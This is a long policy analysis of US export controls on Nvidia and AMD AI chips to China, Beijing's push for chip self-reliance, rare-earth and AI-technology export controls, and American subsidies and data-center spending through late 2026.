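Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits in 2023. The chip was slow at arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, which made it good at inference. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for it, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

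In July the administration reversed itself and said it would allow sales of both. Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replied that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could produce, especially in memory.

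The disagreement is partly about whether to judge China by the few chips it may be able to make that match the H20 or by what it can make in large numbers. Moolenaar cared about the latter and proposed setting the limit just above that level, then raising it as Chinese production improved, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

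Nvidia's H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, partly because Beijing was discouraging purchases.

In November 2025 Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down chip from its then-newest Blackwell generation. A month later he allowed sales of the H200, from the older Hopper generation, and announced that the United States would get 25% of the proceeds. Many in Congress disliked the decision. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block licenses for such sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sacks opposed the bill, agreeing with a post that said it would constrain the president.

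### The January 2026 rule

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licenses to export chips like the H200 to China. Its new rule replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The figures below are derived from the chipmakers' data sheets.

| Chip | TPP (must be under 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second (must be under 6,500) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
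|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but has more and faster memory. The B200 exceeds both limits. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have chosen that limit with AMD's chip in mind.

Besides meeting the limits, the seller must certify that exports will not delay any American order or use foundry capacity that American customers need. Nvidia had opposed a similar provision in a defense bill that would have given American buyers priority, and Congress dropped it. The seller does not have to certify anything about the supply of memory chips, the scarcest component in 2026, though the ban on delaying American orders may cover it indirectly.

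The rule also caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the product came out. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't use this route for another chip designed only for China, like the H800 and H20.

Chinese buyers must also keep military users away from the chips, screen their own customers and name any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also forbids sharing the parameters of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license, unless it gives permission. Read literally, this rule would stop Alibaba's cloud customers from publishing open-weight models they trained on licensed H200s, though BIS would struggle to enforce it inside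 China.

Before export, the chips must pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment. This also lets the government collect its 25%, which is not in the BIS rule. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Chinese officials reportedly worry that someone could tamper with the chips on the way, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

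The easier treatment covers only chips that go to China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses for a Chinese company's data centers anywhere else, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting H200s for Beijing than for Malaysia.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. From December 2025 to May 11, 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The company figures below come from HK01's *黃仁勳辭職｜中國企業申請進口344萬枚先進晶片 港科大申1.2萬枚*.

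| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 658,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | 3,444,160 | 879,868 |

Much of the difference comes from the applications for data centers in Southeast Asia, which BIS returned without action. ByteDance and Alibaba asked for more than 1.1 million chips for Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary alone asked for 508,000.

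The approvals were still large. Each chip is worth at least one H100-equivalent, so 880,000 would add almost a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total AI computing power.

The records also raise doubts about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that every application described the risk of diversion as low. Some named Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix as companies that might install the chips, but New York Times reporters found both companies' offices empty. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies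 since January 2025. The list does not ban exports, but it might have prompted a closer look.

An approval only permits a sale, and few chips shipped at first. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler described "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received roughly 10,000 chips each.

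The Chinese government was approving every purchase separately, and it wanted most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough data center capacity for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was reportedly holding, mostly for Chinese customers, would need about 625 megawatts, more power than all of Hong Kong's data centers have.

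By the autumn, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*, which repeats a Reuters report.

Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and far less in the quarter before. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s had cost about $300,000 in China, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, the sales would amount to about 64,000 chips, though the true number could be closer to 100,000 because the server price includes other parts. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have brought in around $20 billion if sold, so Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of them.

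On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason. The best available estimate is therefore that China bought about one H200 for every ten chips BIS had approved, and that only tens of thousands reached the mainland through official channels.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200, comply with the export rules and also run CUDA. If Beijing lets the cards in, they could keep many more Chinese developers on Nvidia's software than the H200 has.

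### The Institute for Progress's reply

The Institute for Progress disputes almost every step of the case for sales. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published just before Trump allowed H200 sales to China, argues that American chips would add to China's supply without taking business from Huawei. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it would sell every chip it makes anyway. Beijing can also require companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington does.

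IFP also denies that selling an older chip is a small concession. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to match it before late 2027. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters of AI chips still ran mainly on Hopper chips. IFP estimates that a Chinese company could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. For inference, it found that the H200 ranged from nearly as cost-effective as Blackwell to five times worse. It also found that Nvidia's claim that Blackwell was 30 times better at inference compared Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst.

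These comparisons with American chips are dated, since Nvidia is now shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The comparison with Huawei's chips matters more for China's computing power, and the H200 still has an advantage over them.

IFP then estimated how chip exports would affect the two countries' supply of new computing power in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would get 1.3 to 6.7 times as much, depending on how many chips China bought and how well American companies could use Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic. The real effect was far smaller, because BIS limited the number of chips and Beijing kept most of them out.

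IFP had expected Beijing not to interfere with sales of the H200, since China had no chip as good. It was right about demand, as Chinese companies asked for millions of chips and the price of an H200 server in China tripled within a year. Sacks also revised his expectations, saying in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

Beijing's policy seriously weakens the lock-in argument. The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. On those terms, China gets Nvidia chips for training, the work Huawei's chips do worst, and Huawei keeps much of its home market.

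## China's case for self-reliance

Chinese companies have asked for millions of American chips, but the Chinese government has kept most of them out. Officials in Beijing see it as a security risk to rely on chips that another country can cut off, so they are willing to pay more for weaker chips made at home. They also expect China to gain more from spreading AI through its industries than from having the best model.

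The current five-year plan puts the security argument in general terms. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the leadership commits to prepare for "worst-case scenarios" and to secure "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". A narrower plan for electronics manufacturing followed in September 2026. It covers every stage of chipmaking, from design software to materials, because a gap at any one stage can stop all the others. In *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, described the goal as an industry that "cannot be easily crippled, has backups, and can lead in selected areas".

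That goal doesn't require a chip as good as Nvidia's. Bajarin (2026), in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, expects China to accept higher power use and lower performance per chip in return for control. That tradeoff makes sense if foreign supply is unreliable, and Washington has given Beijing good reason to think it is. The US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, worked to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and changed its policy on chip sales to China three times in 2025.

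In 2014, before the American controls, China set out to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, Chan (2026) told the House committee on China in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then in 2022 and 2023, made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. If so, the controls probably sped up China's chip program. Chan still supports keeping the most advanced chips from China, which Chan expects to slow Chinese AI in the near term but not stop it.

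### The races China is running

American AI companies talk a lot about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers instead prioritize self-sufficiency in chips, efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in robots, cars and other machines.

Efficiency matters most to companies that are short of chips, because a model that needs fewer operations per answer lets them serve more people with the chips they have. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text and so needs less arithmetic. Chinese developers also store parameters at low precision, sometimes in just 4 bits each, to save memory. American companies use both methods, but Chan says Chinese companies depend on them more.

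Adoption and robotics favor China for other reasons. Its companies release many of their models as open weights, which has won them users abroad, and its factories already make the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need. The Chinese company Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A model that checks parts on an assembly line can be useful without being the world's best, and it can run on weaker chips.

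The government promotes this kind of use through AI Plus, a program to put AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) translates the program's main document, from August 2025. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) gives the targets for AI agents and devices with built-in AI as more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A related plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others.

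AI Plus lowers the risk of being an early user. A factory owner who might have waited can join a local pilot project or rent computing power, which the five-year plan aims to make cheaper for small companies. Public agencies also buy computing services. This creates steady demand for inference, the work Chinese chips do best.

Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to an official cited by BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). But token counts are a poor measure of value, because an inefficient agent uses more tokens. BOFIT notes that China's AI industry is still not very profitable.

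Beijing also hasn't given up on building the best models. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out that the five-year plan mentions exploring AGI. China's choice is therefore less clear-cut than Chan's account suggests, and its chip import policy has similarly mixed aims.

### Money for chipmakers

A chip startup can spend money for years before it sells anything. Banks want interest in the meantime, and many venture capital funds want to sell their shares within a few years. The Chinese state increasingly solves this by buying shares itself and holding them for a long time, an approach officials call "patient capital".

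The city of Hefei used this approach with the memory maker CXMT. The city's investment company invested an initial 10 million yuan in 2016, when CXMT had no products or customers, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. Hefei would have lost money if CXMT had failed, but owning shares let it profit from CXMT's success, which a subsidy would not have done. In the summer of 2026 CXMT raised $8.6 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai.

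National institutions are copying the approach. China Life, the country's largest insurer, is putting nearly 5 billion yuan (about $737 million) into an eight-year chip fund (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). CXMT leads another fund of 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million), whose other shareholders include a Shanghai state fund, a company linked to Alibaba, and an affiliate of a chipmaking equipment maker (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race*). Customers and suppliers that own part of a chip fund have a reason to help the companies it invests in. The central government's own chip fund, known as the Big Fund, became the third-largest shareholder of the foundry SMIC in June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

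Public listings also bring in private money. Several Chinese designers of AI chips, including Moore Threads and Biren, sold shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong in late 2025 and early 2026. CXMT's listing raised more than six times as much as the China Life and CXMT funds combined. A listing lets a chipmaker expand before it makes a profit, and lets early investors, including the state, sell their shares and back the next company. Listings probably also make it harder for Beijing to let Nvidia back in, because investors who bought shares in Nvidia's Chinese rivals would lose money.

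The five-year plan directs much of this money. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, and banks and local officials take such wording as a guide to what the government will support. Triolo reports that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30% in 2026. This makes it easier for chipmakers to finance expensive new factories.

State investors can be as wrong as private ones, and they may find it harder to abandon a bad investment. City News Service admires the new funds but acknowledges that earlier ones backed failed chip projects and suffered corruption scandals. Buying shares doesn't solve either problem. Officials who own part of a weak company may even have more reason to keep it alive.

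### Limits on buying American chips

Beijing has put pressure on chip buyers because money can help Huawei and its Chinese rivals make chips but can't make customers prefer them to Nvidia's. It first discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

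Trump's decision to allow H200 sales made Beijing's choice between foreign and domestic chips harder, because the H200 was better than any Chinese chip. Officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 and considered requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that a source told Reuters they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

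In July the government relented and agreed to let in some H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and had not changed its long-term aim. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, must approve each purchase.

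Under this system, a company like Alibaba can't design a large data center around the H200, because it doesn't know how many the commission will let in. It has good reason to save its requests for training, where it needs Nvidia most, and to order Chinese chips for everything else. Chinese chipmakers get steadier orders, and their customers have to help fix the software. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90%. American controls and Chinese pressure both contributed to that change, but it's impossible to tell from market share alone which mattered more.

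The exception for training also shows that Beijing cares about the frontier. According to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, regulators eased the limits so that leading developers could keep training models to compete with the best American ones. A government that cared only about spreading AI through industry would have had less reason to ease them.

### Cheap power and the national computing network

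China also tries to get more out of the chips it has. Under a program called East Data, West Computing, companies put data centers in inland regions with plenty of land and energy and connect them to the coastal cities where most users live. The government also plans data centers and power supply together. It aims to lay the foundation for this by 2027, according to CSET's translation of a policy on AI and energy.

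Cheap electricity helps make up for inefficient chips, but electricity costs far less than the chips themselves. An H200 draws about 700 watts, or 1,400 with its share of cooling and other equipment. That comes to about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or around $740 at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the end of October 2026, an H200 server cost about $900,000 in mainland China, or more than $110,000 per chip. A company that needed twice as much electricity to do the same work on Chinese chips would pay only about $740 more a year for each H200 it replaced. That is a small added expense for independence, provided the grid can supply the power.

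China has been adding electricity generating capacity quickly. It installed 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, as Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the DigiChina forum. Solar panels produce far less than their full capacity on average, but the world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of only tens of gigawatts at the end of that year. A data center campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts began operating in August 2026, according to Global Times.

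The national computing network is supposed to connect many such sites. It has eight national hubs, ten data center clusters, and three regions that coordinate computing with energy, according to official figures from a conference in Hunan reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). China has 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each, or more than 520,000 chips in total. The electronics plan of September 2026 supports clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips each.

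The network's operators want to pool this capacity and send work to data centers with spare chips. That would help because local governments built many centers to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the local grid could support them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the five-year plan gives central planners more say over where new centers go. The plan also encourages companies to move to large public clouds. State-backed researchers put China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States. The lower rate suggests that many organizations keep their own small data centers, which usually make poorer use of their chips than a large cloud company would, although it isn't a measure of idle chips.

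Pooling is difficult when the chips differ. A program written for Huawei's chips may not run on those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, without changes. Kong and Li point out that China's mix of hardware and software interfaces makes it expensive to move work around. Beijing has made its network harder to run by encouraging several rivals to Nvidia.

China's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026 by the official count, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. How many H100s this equals depends on the precision of the operations and on whether the total assumes that chips skip zeros, neither of which 24 Chasa specifies.

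| If the total counts | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | 2,592 exaflops would equal |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 989 | 2.6 million H100s |
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 | 1.3 million H100s |
| 8-bit operations, skipping zeros | 3,958 | 0.7 million H100s |

The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but that could be a coincidence. The official total may include different machines. It describes computing power in China, so it presumably leaves out what Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere. The total also includes the full speed of idle chips.

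### Controls on what China sells

Self-reliance would protect China from foreign pressure, and Beijing also wants to be able to pressure other countries. Draft text for the five-year plan combined these aims, seeking both breakthroughs in chips and stronger rare-earth advantages, according to Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages*.

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for seven rare earths. In October 2025 it went further, claiming authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Under that rule, a $100 million machine built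 outside China could have needed Beijing's permission if it contained $100,000 worth of Chinese rare earths. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign products bound for China through its foreign direct product rule.

The threat got results. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended the October rules. The law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that the United States agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. It lists only the October announcements among the suspended rare-earth rules, so the April license requirement appears to remain in force.

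China extended both suspensions in November 2026, but only for two months, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) report. The present position is:

| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027; sellers still need licenses and may not supply the US military |
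| Licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules, including the 0.1% threshold | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Registration before exporting listed AI and other technologies | October 2026 | In force until a final list replaces it |

The trade truce between the two countries also expires on January 10, so Beijing can bring back the October rules then. But using this leverage weakens it over time. American officials are already urging other countries to find new suppliers of critical minerals, for the same reason that China wants its own chips. Mines and refineries take years to build, though, so the leverage should last for a while.

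The newest controls concern technology. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited or restricted exports. The draft would ban 14 and require licenses for the other 26. For large AI models, a company would need a license to export the parameters or important private know-how if the model met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk (2026) sets out:

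- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model had reached that level by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on public tests of performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft names no particular ranking, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

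The ministries allowed a month for comments but began collecting information before the list was final. Companies must already register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or let a foreign company take control of them. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators had the sale reversed after a security review. Under the draft, such a sale would need an export license even if the company had moved abroad.

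These rules could hurt Chinese companies in the race for adoption. The companies have won users worldwide by publishing their models, and a license requirement could make them slower to publish the best ones. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

### What self-reliance costs

Much of the burden of self-reliance falls on companies that train the most advanced models, as DeepSeek's trouble training R2 on Huawei's chips suggests. Restricting imports also does more harm when domestic supply is short. Chan considers manufacturing capacity for advanced chips China's main near-term bottleneck, so some of the Nvidia chips kept out probably have no replacement.

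It is hard to say how far this has set China back. BOFIT cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. American controls and a lack of money each caused part of that gap. BOFIT also cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025. Beijing's limits on the H200 made the chip shortage worse in 2026, but China was already behind by then.

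Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products for inference, which Beijing has reserved for Chinese chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered three million RTX Pro 5500 cards mainly for this work, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. At $11,400 each, the cards would cost nearly twice what Alibaba invested in total in the year to March 2026. Nvidia has warned that it may deliver only 5% to 10% of what customers requested, because orders from China exceed six million cards and it can make at most three million worldwide in 2027. Even if Beijing approved every purchase, these companies would still need many Chinese chips.

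## The case for outbuilding China with private capital and subsidies

The United States can also try to build more than China does, whatever chips China manages to buy or make. Supporters of this approach expect the country with the most chips, chip factories and power plants to lead in AI. They see money as America's main advantage, since its companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centers. They want the government to bring chipmaking home and remove obstacles to construction. Supporters can favor or oppose export controls.

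The Trump administration adopted this approach in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which devotes one of its three parts to infrastructure. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who advised the president on science, AI and national security, wrote that "the AI race is America's to win." The trade publication Capacity reported that the plan promised to cut "bureaucratic red tape" and to "Build, Baby, Build". The plan also aimed to develop financial markets for computing power, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2025).

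Many companies agreed. The White House published endorsements from the chip designer Arm, which expected data centers to go up faster, and from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who praised the plan for removing roadblocks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to help the country add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. Companies like OpenAI would benefit directly from such policies.

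### Subsidies, tariffs and permits

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 created the main subsidies, which are $39 billion to support chip manufacturing and a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in a chip factory. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35%, but only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. For a large investor, the credit is worth much more than the grants. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona plants, which would cover only 4% of the $165 billion it later decided to invest there.

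Those plants are the policy's clearest success. The first began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost 5% to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. AI companies can afford the extra cost because the processor is a small part of what they pay for a finished AI chip.

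Intel, the largest American chipmaker, has had more trouble. It won billions of dollars in grants but postponed the opening of its planned Ohio factory from 2025 to at least 2030. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel's shares in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had promised but not yet paid. Taxpayers will profit if Intel recovers, much as the city of Hefei did from its stake in CXMT. But Intel needs customers for its factories as well as money. The government also now has a financial reason to favor Intel over other chipmakers.

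Tariffs are an awkward tool for this purpose because a tax on imported chips also makes American data centers more expensive. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies that build in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, and exempted chips for American data centers. The threat may have achieved more than the tariff, since Taiwan agreed that month that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, though companies can take years to carry out such pledges and don't always do so.

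The government has also tried to speed up construction. In July 2025, the president ordered agencies to review large data centers faster, including any that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand. The Energy Department offered developers land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. These measures help with federal reviews, but local governments decide most zoning questions, and developers on federal land still need a power supply.

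American production remains incomplete. As of early 2026, TSMC could make Blackwell processors in Arizona but had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

| Step | Where it mostly happened in early 2026 | American capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Making Blackwell processors | Taiwan | TSMC's first Arizona plant, in production |
| Making Rubin processors | Taiwan | TSMC's second Arizona plant, planned for 2027 |
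| Making high-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Micron factories under construction |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Amkor plant in Arizona, planned for 2028 |
| Assembling servers | Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere | Foxconn and Wistron plants in Texas |

Until the packaging plants open, the Arizona factories offer little protection against losing access to Taiwan. TSMC also introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first, and the government there wants it to keep doing so.

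### How much the companies are spending

Public subsidies are small compared with what the largest cloud companies spend. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expected five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu) about $102 billion. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* reproduces a Goldman note with rounder numbers for the same companies, over $750 billion and $100 billion.

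The Chinese figure now looks too low. The credit rating agency Moody's expected leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $20 billion in the quarter to June 2026, or $80 billion at an annual rate, and ByteDance may spend up to $70 billion this year. Moody's put spending by the six largest American companies at more than $785 billion, between five and six times the Chinese total.

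The American companies' own guidance is similar. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft said in October that they would spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend the most, $220 billion.

Not all of this money goes to AI or stays in the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts from a consensus forecast of $794 billion for the American hyperscalers. It subtracts their 2022 spending, adds other companies, and estimates where each project is. The result is $581 billion of AI investment inside the United States in 2026, about 1.8% of the country's economic output.

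To turn that into gigawatts, one needs the price of a data center and its chips. Goldman assumes about $42 billion per gigawatt, according to 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) has a similar figure, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware. At Goldman's price:

- **United States:** $581 billion ÷ $42 billion = about 14 gigawatts.
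- **China:** Buildings and land make up about 30% of Goldman's $42 billion, or $12.6 billion. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that construction costs 40% less in China, which would bring the total down to about $37 billion per gigawatt. Moody's $140 billion would then buy just under 4 gigawatts.

The price per gigawatt is the weakest part of this calculation. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares the research firm Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion with Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion. Foxconn's chairman has since said that a gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's new Rubin chips costs up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At this range of prices, the United States would get 10 to 17 gigawatts. Some of the money also pays for sites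 that will open later, and Goldman's total includes companies that don't build data centers.

The Chinese result has further problems. Chinese companies spend some of their money in Malaysia and other countries, and export controls make their chips more expensive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls raise the companies' cost of computing power by about 60%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out much of what the Chinese state builds. Beijing plans a national network of data centers costing 2 trillion yuan over five years. That is about $60 billion a year, which Trivium China (2026) calls "peanuts", but it would add more than 40% to the companies' own spending if none of the money overlapped.

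Forecasts of total data center capacity show a much smaller American lead. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025, and expects 100 and 67 by 2030. Moody's describes this as a widening gap, which is true in gigawatts, but China's capacity would rise from 54% of America's to 67%. These figures cover data centers of every kind, including many with no AI chips. They show that China can build and power data centers, but not that it can fill them with good chips.

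### Whether the money will last

Until 2026 the largest companies could pay for their data centers from the cash their businesses produced, but most no longer can. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of the year and took in $498 billion from operations, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares.

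In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft still brought in more than it spent. Investors disliked the results, and the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

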